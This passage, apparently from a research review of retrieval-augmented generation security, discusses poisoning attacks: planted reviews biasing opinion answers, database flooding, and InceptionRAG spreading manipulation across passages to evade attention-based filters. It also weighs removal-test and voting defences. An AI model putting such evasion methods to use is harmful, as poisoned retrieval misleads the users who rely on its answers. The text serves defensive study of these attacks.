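The argument also applies only to attackers who want a particular wrong answer. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether the filter would detect attempts to change the style of a response or extract private data. Kumar and colleagues exclude attacks on opinions because a question with several acceptable answers has no stable answer to compare. For example, if someone asks whether a phone is worth buying, removing almost any review may change the wording of the response, so a planted review could bias the response without standing out.

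Kumar and colleagues also exclude attacks that flood a database with irrelevant text to push useful passages out of the results. In these attacks, no retrieved passage needs to influence the answer. The model fails because the useful passages are missing, so removing retrieved passages cannot restore the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues report a 72.3% attack success rate for InceptionRAG on Natural Questions under the AV Filter, which suggests that spreading the manipulation over several passages can leave less of a trace in attention.

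That figure is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not state the filter's α, its removal budget, the value of its predefined threshold or the model that supplied the attention weights. The last omission matters because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the answers, does not expose its attention weights. They also report that 90.4% of the attacks that worked without a defence still worked with the filter. Since 88.0% worked without a defence, the ASR with the filter should have been at least 79.6%, so the two figures do not agree.

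Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that, like Certified Robust RAG, has the model answer from each passage separately, and then takes a majority vote. This prevents the passages from jointly influencing any single answer. The defence lowered the ASR on all their datasets but clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA.

### A trace that exists but takes too long to find

Choudhary and colleagues end with the open question of whether an attacker could build an attack whose influence is present in the data but computationally infeasible to detect. Cryptography offers a precedent. The output of a good cipher differs from random noise, and someone with unlimited time could find the difference by trying every key, but no known method can find it in reasonable time.

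For small retrieved sets, the removal test suggests that limited computing power does not prevent detection, at least when the attacker wants one wrong answer and controls a minority of the passages. If honest evidence is plentiful, 385 runs are enough to find any combination of up to four poisoned passages among ten, regardless of what the passages look like or how the model processes them. If honest evidence is scarce, the test can fail, but for lack of information rather than computing power.

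The question remains open for large sets of passages. Some systems give a model fifty or more at once, and an operator cannot test trillions of combinations. A defender would need a shortcut, such as attention, to decide which passages to remove first. An attacker who could defeat every practical shortcut would have the kind of attack that Choudhary and colleagues describe, even though an exhaustive search would eventually expose it.
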